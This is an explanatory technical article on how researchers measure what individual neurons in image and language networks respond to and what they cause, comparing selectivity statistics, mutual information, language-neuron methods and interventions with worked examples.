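# Measuring what a neuron responds to and what it causes in a neural network

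## What a neuron is, and what it means to measure its role

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It does this through many small computations, each producing a single number. A neuron (or unit) is the part of the network that computes one of these numbers, and its activation is that number's value for a given input. A toy network may have four neurons, while a large language model has hundreds of thousands.

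Training determines what each neuron does, not a designer, so researchers have to find out by measurement. Some statistics describe how a neuron's activation varies with the input, while others describe how the network's output changes when someone alters the neuron. The two kinds can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron, and they are easy to confuse.

### How a layer computes its activations

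Most networks arrange their neurons in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function φ:

h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) writes this computation for a whole layer as H = φ(XW + b), where each column of the matrix W holds one neuron's weights. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 has a total of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 on the input (2, 1), so its activation is 2. On the input (1, 3) the total is −2, so the activation is 0. Without the bend at zero, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

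The last layer of a classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The loss measures how wrong the network was. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) gives this definition alongside softmax and ReLU. In the example above, the loss is about 0.13 if the first answer was correct and about 2.13 if the second was. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the average loss.

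### Feature maps in image networks

Image networks mostly use a different kind of layer, the convolutional layer, in which a small grid of weights (a kernel) slides across the picture. At each position, the layer multiplies the kernel's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* gives an example with a three-by-three image, whose pixels have the values 0 to 8 in reading order, and a two-by-two kernel with 0 and 1 in its top row and 2 and 3 in its bottom row. In the top left corner, the kernel covers the pixels 0, 1, 3 and 4, which gives 0·0 + 1·1 + 2·3 + 3·4 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43, and the four results, arranged in a two-by-two grid, form a feature map.

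Another kernel from the same chapter has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side. For a picture of a vertical black band on a white background, it gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 elsewhere. If the picture is turned on its side, the whole map is 0, because this kernel detects only vertical edges.

Every number in a feature map is computed with the same weights, so the map is one detector applied at many positions. For this reason, "neuron" in an image network normally means the whole map. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses "unit" in this sense. It studies VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The network's last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a signal at every position in the image. To get one number per photograph, a researcher has to summarize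 the map, for instance by taking its highest value. To remove a unit, Bau and colleagues set its output to zero.

### Neurons in a transformer

The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called the feed-forward block, works on each position separately.

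Both blocks add their results to the vector they start from rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023).

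An MLP block does its work in two steps. It computes a set of hidden values from the residual stream, much as an ordinary layer would, and then an output projection turns those hidden values back into a vector of the stream's size. An MLP neuron is one of the hidden values, after the activation function and before the output projection. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models for proteins, writes the block's output as a sum with one term per neuron:

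output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its fixed vector. Each neuron can therefore change the residual stream only along the direction of vᵢ, by an amount that depends on hᵢ. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons. Each gated neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and its activation is the product of the two resulting numbers, one of which first passes through a smooth relative of ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that such a neuron can have a strongly negative activation, which makes it subtract its output vector from the stream. A low activation in these models therefore does not mean that the neuron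 is idle. The incoming weights and the output vector are also separate sets of numbers, so what drives a neuron need not resemble what it adds.

Where in the block one measures affects the result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of components that could preserve subject-verb agreement while every other component of the same kind was held at its average value. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the components were hidden values than when they were the numbers after the output projection. They suggest this is probably because the activation function acts on each hidden value separately, which makes individual hidden values more natural units of analysis than the coordinates of the output vector. With a better selection method, about 200 neurons preserved the behaviour almost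 completely. This is a fair reason to take single neurons seriously again, after many researchers had given up on them as too tangled to study and moved to features learned by a second network.

The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, use it for one output dimension of an attention head, which is different from an MLP neuron.

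### What drives a neuron, and what it changes

One can ask two things about a neuron. What makes it active? And what would change in the output if its activation were different?

A researcher can find out what makes a neuron active just by running the network on many inputs, recording the activations and looking for a pattern. Suppose the neuron is active on pictures of trees. Bau and colleagues then ask whether this is a spurious correlation or whether the neuron has a causal role in how the network processes trees, and further observation cannot answer that question.

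A barometer is the standard example of correlation without causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* also uses it. The barometer's reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both, but moving the dial by hand doesn't change the weather. In a neural network, the input plays the role of air pressure. Both the neuron's activation and the output depend on the input, so the two can be perfectly correlated even if the input affects the output only through paths that bypass the neuron.

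Intervention breaks the tie. An experimenter sets the neuron to a chosen value and observes what follows. In causal modelling, the notation for this is the do-operator, which *External Validity* (2015) defines as replacing the equation for one variable with a constant while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For a neuron h and a value v, do(h = v) means running the network as usual up to h, replacing the computed activation with v, and recomputing everything downstream.

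The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the operation with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the meat depends on the flame. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If some outside means sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high. The intervention affects only what depends on the flame. In the same way, do(h = v) can change later layers but not the input or the layers before h.

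Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small network as a causal model with one equation per layer, so setting a neuron to zero overrides one part of one equation. The network has no randomness, so the input and the intervention determine the output. A doctor can never see the same patient both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same input, changing a single number, and any difference in the output is due to that change.

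The causal effect of the change on an input x is then

M(x; do(h = v)) − M(x)

where M is some stated measure of the output: a logit, the loss, or simply whether the answer is right. The measure has to be stated because an intervention can shift a logit and leave the answer alone. So does the value v, since setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average are different experiments. An average effect also depends on which inputs went into it, and Asiaee wants researchers to declare both the inputs and the interventions that a reported figure covers.

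The notation distinguishes two quantities that can be confused. P(yes | h = 1) is the share of "yes" answers among inputs on which h happens to be 1. P(yes | do(h = 1)) is the share of "yes" answers when somebody sets h to 1 on every input. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that action is "fundamentally different" from observation.

A network's weights determine every causal effect, but someone who can read them still needs interventions to measure most of those effects. To work out what a changed activation would do several layers later, one has to redo the computation with the changed value, which is the same as intervening. One can read the effect directly from the weights only for neurons next to the output.

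Watching neurons and intervening on them can also give different results in practice. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. Two of its 20 hidden values correlated strongly with a running count. The researchers copied both values from one run into another to try to transfer the count, but the network then behaved as the new count required only about 40% of the time, and its mistakes followed no consistent pattern.

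Kadir and colleagues found something similar in five language models that had to copy a domain name or IP address out of a prompt. They ranked neurons by how well their activation separated these prompts from arithmetic questions, and again by how much the probability of the correct answer fell when they set the neuron to zero. The two methods identified the same responsible neuron in one of the five models. Recording activations is still useful because it takes little compute and narrows the search. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recommends using it to find the activity patterns that an experimenter should then remove or alter.

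Measuring what a neuron responds to and measuring what it causes both come from neuroscience. Physiologists have long plotted a cell's firing against some property of the stimulus (a tuning curve) or mapped out which stimuli make it fire (its receptive field). According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), perhaps the most famous receptive fields are those that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in 1959, of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. To learn what a part of the brain causes, researchers damage it and see which ability suffers, which is called a lesion study. Morcos and Barrett (2018) applied this method to artificial networks in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. Silencing one neuron in an artificial network takes a line of code, whereas silencing exactly one cell in a living brain is hard,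 although light-controlled neurons have made it easier.

### A network with four neurons

A very small network is enough to show how the various statistics come apart. Its input is a single bit c, which is 0 and 1 equally often. The right answer is "yes" when c = 1 and "no" when c = 0. There are four neurons:

- h₁ = c
- h₂ = c
- h₃ = 1, whatever the input
- h₄ = c

All four fit the layer formula with ReLU. For h₁, h₂ and h₄ the weight on c is 1 and the bias 0; for h₃ the weight is 0 and the bias 1. The output is the weighted sum

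S = h₁ + h₂ + 2·h₃ + 0·h₄

and the network answers "yes" when S is at least 3. There are only two possible inputs, so one can check it completely:

| c | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | S | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes | yes |

The network's output is always correct. Its first two neurons, h₁ and h₂, are redundant because they are copies of each other and enter the sum with the same weight. The third, h₃, is constant, so its activation carries no information about c, but it supplies 2 of the 3 points that a "yes" requires. The fourth, h₄, is an unused detector. It tracks the input as accurately as h₁ does, but its outgoing weight is 0, so nothing downstream depends on it.

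The difference between seeing h₄ = 1 and setting it is as large as it can be for a neuron that has no effect. Whenever h₄ is 1, the answer is "yes", so P(yes | h₄ = 1) = 1. If we set h₄ to 1 on every input, the network still outputs "yes" exactly when c = 1, which is half the time, so P(yes | do(h₄ = 1)) = 1/2.

h₁ and h₄ have identical activations on every input. Any statistic computed from activations and answers alone must therefore give them the same value, even though h₄, unlike h₁, does not feed into the sum.

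## How much a neuron's activation changes with the class of the input

A researcher can run many labelled inputs through a network, record one neuron's activation on each, and group the activations by class. Several measures quantify how much these groups differ. Almost all of them use only activations and class labels, so they cannot distinguish h₁ from h₄ in the four-neuron network.

### The class selectivity index

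The best-known statistic compares averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. They calculate the neuron's mean activation for each class on test inputs, then take the highest of these means (μ_max) and the mean over all the other classes (μ_rest):

selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

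For a feature map, the activation is first averaged over all positions. The index is 0 if the neuron has the same mean activation for every class and 1 if it is active for only one class. A neuron that is never active would give 0/0, which is counted as 0.

In the example network, h₁ has a mean of 1 when c = 1 and 0 when c = 0, so its index is (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1. The same goes for h₂ and h₄. The constant neuron h₃ has an index of (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.

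The formula assumes that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU but not in general. Class means of 1 and −0.9 would give an index of 19. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, a 2021 study of networks that estimate distance from a single photograph, avoids such results by using absolute values. However, a neuron that averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other then gets an index of 0. The study also calculates the index expected from a neuron with random responses, a useful baseline because some class will have the highest mean by chance alone.

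Even for a ReLU neuron, adding a constant to every activation changes the index. If a neuron's activation is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, its index is 1. If adding 10 to its bias raises the activations to 10 and 11, the classes are just as easy to tell apart, but the index drops to 1/21, or about 0.05.

The index also ignores how activations vary within a class. A neuron that is active on one dog picture in a hundred, and on nothing else, has an index of 1. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on about 5,200 units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and concluded that the index gives misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. The most selective units failed to respond to many pictures of their supposed class, or responded to many pictures of other classes, or both.

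### Activation probability, d-prime and AUC

A second approach is to count how often the neuron is active. After choosing a threshold, usually zero, one compares two classes A and B:

difference in activation probability = P(active | A) − P(active | B)

We estimate each probability as the share of sampled inputs of that class on which the activation exceeds the threshold. The difference is 1 for h₁, h₂ and h₄, and 0 for h₃, which is always active. The difference ignores how far the activation is above or below the threshold. For example, it is 0 if a neuron's activation is always 5 for one class and always 1 for the other.

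The statistic d′ (d-prime) comes from signal detection theory, and it compares the gap between two means with the spread around them:

d′ = |μ_A − μ_B| / ((σ_A + σ_B)/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the activation within a class. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) used this form of d′ to measure how selective a network's units were for scenes, tools and faces. This form assumes that the two classes have similar standard deviations. Adding a constant to every activation or doubling them all doesn't change d′. In the example network, activations don't vary within a class, so d′ would be 1/0 for h₁ and 0/0 for h₃. If noise gave h₁ a standard deviation of 0.25 in each class, its d′ would be 4.

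The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. It is the probability that a random input from class A produces a higher activation than a random input from class B, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(h_A > h_B) + ½ P(h_A = h_B)

One can estimate the AUC by comparing the neuron's activation on each sampled input from class A with its activation on each one from class B. Suppose the activations are 2, 3 and 5 for class A and 1, 2 and 4 for class B. The activation from A is higher in six of the nine pairs and equal in one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 6.5/9, or 0.72. The name comes from an equivalent method, in which one lowers a threshold step by step, plots the share of A above it against the share of B above it, and measures the area under the curve.

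An AUC of 0.5 means the neuron favours neither class. Values below 0.5 mean it is more active for B, so the distance from 0.5 measures the strength of the preference. The AUC is 1 for h₁, h₂ and h₄, and 0.5 for h₃ because every pair is a tie. If both distributions are bell curves with equal spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76.

Neurons can respond differently to different classes without any training. Sederberg and Nemenman (2019), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, simulated brain circuits with random connections and gave them fast or slow trains of pulses. On average, about 35% of the cells had an AUC further from 0.5 than expected from shuffled labels, although the average distance from 0.5 was only 0.04. So a neuron's preference for a class does not show that the network learned to represent that class in that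 neuron.

Rare classes cause a different problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested statistics that score how well a concept describes a neuron. One check deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which should lower the score. AUC and the plain difference between the mean activations with and without the concept both failed the paper's checks.

For example, suppose a neuron has activation 1 on exactly the 20 inputs out of 1,000 that show a zebra, and 0 on the rest. The mean difference and the AUC are both 1. If we delete ten of the zebra labels, the unlabelled group contains 980 zeros and ten ones, so its mean is about 0.01. The mean difference falls only to 0.99 and the AUC to 0.995, even though only half of the neuron's active inputs are still labelled.

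### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Uncertainty here means entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 1 bit for two equally common classes and 3.32 bits for ten. For an activation T and a class Y,

I(T; Y) = Σ p(t, y) log₂ [p(t, y) / (p(t) p(y))]

where the sum runs over every combination of an activation value t and a class y. For h₁, only two combinations occur: activation 0 with class 0, and activation 1 with class 1. Each has probability ½, while p(t)p(y) is ¼, so each contributes ½ · log₂ 2 = ½. The total is 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty there was. For h₃, p(t) is 1, so both logarithms are log₂ 1 = 0 and the mutual information is 0 bits.

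Unlike the other statistics, mutual information detects any kind of dependence between activation and class. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a neuron's activation is always 1 for class A and either 0 or 2, equally often, for class B. The class means are equal, so the selectivity index and d′ are both 0, and the AUC is 0.5. But the activation always determines the class, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

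The generality of mutual information makes it harder to estimate. Activations are real numbers, so researchers normally sort them into bins and count how often each bin occurs with each class. With too many bins, each input gets its own bin. Knowing the bin is then enough to know the class, so even a neuron with random activations seems perfectly informative.

*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) used only two bins, with the threshold at 0 for ReLU neurons and at 0.5 for sigmoid neurons, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. For images of handwritten digits, this gave 20 combinations of bin and class, with 12,000 validation images spread across them. Finer bins hardly changed the ranking of neurons within a layer. However, a neuron with two bins can never have more than 1 bit of mutual information, no matter how many classes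 there are.

The values for separate neurons can't simply be added to get their value as a group. In the example network, h₁ and h₂ have 1 bit each but only 1 bit together, because h₂ repeats h₁. Neurons can also have more bits together than the sum of their separate values, as in an example from Amjad and colleagues. Suppose the class is "yes" when exactly one of two binary neurons is on. If each neuron is on half the time, independently of the other, then each has 0 bits on its own, but together they determine the class.

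They also warn against comparing neurons from different layers. In their digit classifiers, the mutual information between single neurons and the class tended to rise with depth. A later layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the class than the layer that feeds it, so they interpret the rise as a sign of growing redundancy.

### Why rankings can reverse

With more than two classes, the statistics can disagree about which neuron is more selective. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. One neuron has activation 1 for a single class and 0 for the other nine. Another has activation 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five.

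The first neuron has a selectivity index of 1. For the second, μ_max is 1 and four of the other nine classes also have a mean of 1, so μ_rest is 4/9 and the index is (5/9)/(13/9) = 0.38. But the second neuron has higher mutual information with the class. It halves the number of possible classes on every input, which gives 1 bit. The first neuron identifies the class one time in ten, which gives log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and otherwise rules out only one class, which gives log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits. Its average is 0.1 · 3.32 + 0.9 · 0.15 = 0.47 bits.

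Mutual information is therefore an average over classes. Amjad and colleagues also use the maximum over classes, which they call Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity:

KL selectivity = max over y of Σ p(t | y) log₂ [p(t | y) / p(t)]

This is 3.32 bits for the first neuron and 1 bit for the second, which ranks them in the same order as the selectivity index. The table lists the results. For the ten-class neurons, the activation probability, d′ and AUC compare one class for which the neuron is active with the other nine combined.

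| Statistic | h₁, h₂, h₄ | h₃ | On for 1 class of 10 | On for 5 classes of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Difference in activation probability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| d′ | undefined | undefined | undefined | 2.24 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| KL selectivity (bits) | 1 | 0 | 3.32 | 1 |

The selectivity index and mutual information can also lead to opposite conclusions about how informative a trained network's neurons are about class. Morcos and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with and without batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training. Batch normalization lowered the selectivity index of the feature maps but raised their mutual information with the class.

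### Language-specific neurons

In language models, the class is often the language of the text. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a widely used method for this case, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It has four steps:

1. Run text in each language through the model (they used 100 million tokens per language from Wikipedia). For each neuron, record the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. Call this share p_k.
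2. Divide each share by the sum over all languages, so that the results add up to 1: q_k = p_k / (p₁ + p₂ + …).
3. Compute the entropy of these numbers, −Σ q_k log q_k. It is low if the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, but drop those that are rarely active. A neuron counts as specific to a language only if its p_k for that language exceeds a cut-off, which is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the cut-off was 0.515.

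Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and on 5% of the tokens in each of six other languages. Dividing each share by their sum, 0.9, gives a q of 0.67 for French and 0.056 for each of the others, so the entropy is 1.78 bits. Equal activity in all seven languages would give 2.81 bits. If every share were a hundred times smaller, the entropy would still be 1.78 bits, even though the neuron would almost never be active. The cut-off in the last step removes such neurons.

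In LLaMA-2 70B, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Only 836 were specific to English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. Most of the selected neurons were in the first few and last few layers. When Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero, the model's predictions got worse mainly for text in that language.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as "specific" if its entropy is low enough. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in LLaMA-2 were shared by both languages. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) therefore adds a category of "language-related" neurons between the specific and the general ones.

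The selection also depends on choices that have little to do with the neuron. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, describes it as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) write in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the score also depends on which languages the researcher includes. Suppose the French neuron above is also active on 60% of Spanish tokens. Its entropy is 1.89 bits, and it counts as a neuron for both languages. Without Spanish in the study, its entropy drops to 1.56 bits and it appears to be purely French.

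Many of the neurons that LAPE identifies as specific to Hindi are probably better described as specific to its usual script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, took sentences in languages such as Hindi and rewrote them in the Latin alphabet. They then ran LAPE separately on the original and rewritten text in Llama 3.2 1B. The two sets of neurons typically shared less than 30% of their combined members, and the rewritten text had almost no neurons in common with English. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, and the overlap often stayed above 70% for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. The same pattern held in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. These models could translate the rewritten text fairly well, so the pattern isn't simply due to a failure to understand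 it.

Selectivity statistics show that a neuron's activations differ between two sets of inputs, but not which difference between the inputs causes this.

LAPE's cut-off at zero causes trouble as well, since gated neurons can have meaningful negative activations. Mondal and colleagues tried a threshold at the 90th percentile of activations instead, and got a largely different set of neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) does away with the threshold on activations and compares whole distributions. For each pair of languages, it measures the area that the two distributions share:

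overlap = ∫ min(p_A(v), p_B(v)) dv

where p_A(v) is the density of activation value v in language A, estimated with a histogram of 400 bins. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never coincide. If the two languages are equally common, the best possible guess from the activation is right with probability 1 − overlap/2. The method selects a neuron if it can split the languages into two groups with little overlap between any language in one group and any in the other.

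In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons for single languages and the overlap method selected 2,972, with 989 in common. Each selected neuron's activation was then replaced with its average on the other languages. Per neuron, this harmed predictions in the target language 4.9 times as much for the overlap method's selection as for LAPE's. The difference was clearest for English, where the replacement did no measurable harm with LAPE's neurons but raised the loss by 1.47 with the overlap method's. Most of the overlap method's English neurons had a negative average activation on English text, so a method that counts positive activations would miss them. Changing the activations of randomly chosen neurons by a similar amount had about 1% of the effect, so the size of the change does not explain the result.

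The same study found that LAPE works on only part of a gated neuron. It normally uses the gate, one of the two numbers multiplied to give the activation. The gate is positive about 25% of the time, and that share varies between languages. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so how often it is positive gives little information about language. Selecting neurons by the product while still altering the gate reduced the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages from 23 to 4.5 for LAPE, and from 274 to 194 for the overlap method.

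It is less clear what these neurons do. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that they help move the model's internal representations between a space shared by all languages and a separate space for each language. Mondal and colleagues tried to improve a model's performance in its weaker languages by changing these neurons' activations and by retraining the neurons, but found no consistent improvement on natural language inference or question answering.

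### Sensitivity to a single input variable

The problem with script and language arises because they normally occur together. Similarly, a neuron that is more active on pictures of cows may be responding to the grass in the background. One way to separate such influences is to change one part of the input and leave the rest alone.

Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, used a statistic of this kind, the activation difference, on a network that classified simulated particle collisions. Each collision was described by 19 numbers, such as momenta and angles. To measure a neuron's sensitivity to one of them, they took a collision, replaced that number with its value from another collision, and recorded how much the neuron's activation changed. They averaged the size of the change over many such replacements and divided by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation:

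activation difference for variable i = average of |h(x) − h(x with xᵢ resampled)| / σ_h

The division corrects for the fact that some neurons have a larger range of activations than others.

In the example network, the only input variable is c. A resampled c differs from the original half the time, and h₁ then changes by 1, so the average change is 0.5. The standard deviation of h₁ is also 0.5, so the activation difference, which is the ratio of the two, is 1. The result for h₄ is the same. For h₃, the average change and the standard deviation are both 0, so the ratio is undefined.

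Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation is h = 3a + b, where a and b are independent and each is 0 or 1 equally often. Resampling a changes h by 1.5 on average, and resampling b changes it by 0.5. The standard deviation of h is 1.58, so the activation differences are 0.95 for a and 0.32 for b. They rank the inputs correctly, but they don't add up to 1, so they are not shares of a whole. Because the formula uses absolute changes, it also doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the activation.

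Resampling treats the input variables as independent, which Roxlo and Reece acknowledge is an approximation. When variables are strongly related, resampling creates inputs that never occur in real data. Suppose a and b are always equal in real data, and a neuron computes ReLU(a − b). The neuron is never active on a real input, but resampling a alone sometimes makes it active.

Unlike the other statistics here, the activation difference comes from an intervention, because the experimenter changes the input and recomputes the neuron's activation. It measures the input's effect on the neuron, not the neuron's effect on the output, so h₄ still gets the same value as h₁. Roxlo and Reece also used it to measure the effect of one neuron on another, by resampling the activation of a neuron in an earlier layer instead of an input variable.

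## Whether a neuron that responds to a concept detects it

When zebras are rare, a neuron can be far more active on zebras than on anything else even though most of the pictures that activate it contain no zebra. The selectivity index and AUC compare activations between classes but do not account for how common each class is. They can show that a neuron responds more to a concept, but calling the neuron a detector also requires knowing how often the concept is present when the neuron is active.

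### Precision, recall, F1 and IoU

Suppose a concept is present in 1% of inputs. A neuron is active on 90% of the inputs that contain it and on 5% of the rest. In 10,000 inputs, that gives:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Neuron inactive | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The neuron is 18 times as likely to be active when the concept is present. But only 90 of the 585 inputs that activate it contain the concept, because the 5% applies to 9,900 inputs and the 90% to only 100. Four statistics describe the match between neuron and concept:

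- precision = P(concept | active) = 90/585 = 0.15
- recall = P(active | concept) = 90/100 = 0.90
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.26
- IoU (intersection over union) = inputs with both / inputs with at least one = 90/595 = 0.15

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. It equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank neurons in the same order.

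If this neuron's activation is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, its selectivity index is 0.89 and its AUC is 0.93, so it looks like a good detector by both measures. But its accuracy, the share of inputs on which it is active if the concept is present and inactive if the concept is absent, is 95%, which is lower than the 99% accuracy of a neuron that is never active.

Precision depends on the data as well as the neuron. If half of the inputs contained the concept, the same neuron would have a precision of 0.95 and an IoU of 0.86.

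In the four-neuron network, h₁, h₂ and h₄ score 1 on all four statistics as detectors of c = 1. This makes h₄ a perfect detector, even though nothing in the network uses it. The constant neuron h₃ has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which is the frequency of c = 1.

### The cut-off for calling a neuron active

All four statistics need a cut-off above which the neuron counts as active. Suppose the neuron above has graded activations, and the 90% and 5% came from a medium cut-off. Other cut-offs might give these results:

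| Cut-off | Active, concept present | Active, concept absent | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 3,960 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 90 | 495 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| High | 50 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Top 10 inputs | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Lowering the cut-off never reduces recall. It usually reduces precision, since the inputs it adds are less likely to contain the concept. F1 and IoU are highest at an intermediate cut-off.

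Zero is a natural cut-off for a ReLU neuron, which contributes nothing to the next layer when its activation is 0. But precision and recall then depend on the neuron's bias. If we add 10 to every activation, the neuron is active on every input, so its recall is 1 and its precision equals the frequency of the concept.

A percentile cut-off, such as the top 5% of activations, avoids this problem but fixes in advance the share of inputs that count as active. If that share is α and a share p of inputs contains the concept, precision can't exceed p/α, recall can't exceed α/p, and IoU can't exceed the smaller of these two ratios. For a concept in 1% of inputs, even an ideal neuron has a precision of at most 0.2 with a top-5% cut-off and a recall of at most 0.1 with a top-0.1% cut-off.

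### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Researchers also use these statistics to judge whether a word or phrase describes a neuron well. Oikarinen and colleagues call P(concept | active) "recall" and P(active | concept) "precision", the reverse of common use, because they ask how well a label predicts the neuron's activity. An input that contains the concept but doesn't activate the neuron is then a false positive, whereas it would be a false negative if the neuron were the predictor. They say that the choice of predictor is arbitrary. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses the common names.

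Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the first three. Under the common names, four possible labels score as follows:

| Label | Precision, P(concept \| active) | Recall, P(active \| concept) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
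| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and recall gives "dog" and "cat" that same score. IoU is the only one of these metrics that scores "pet", the correct label, above the other three.

They turned this example into two sanity checks. One deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The other doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which makes the concept too broad. If the original concept described the neuron correctly, both changes should lower its score. They tried 18 statistics on eight sets of neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a statistic had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test.

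The five metrics that passed were F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The table shows how often the score dropped for the real neurons.

| Statistic | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| AUC | 53% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
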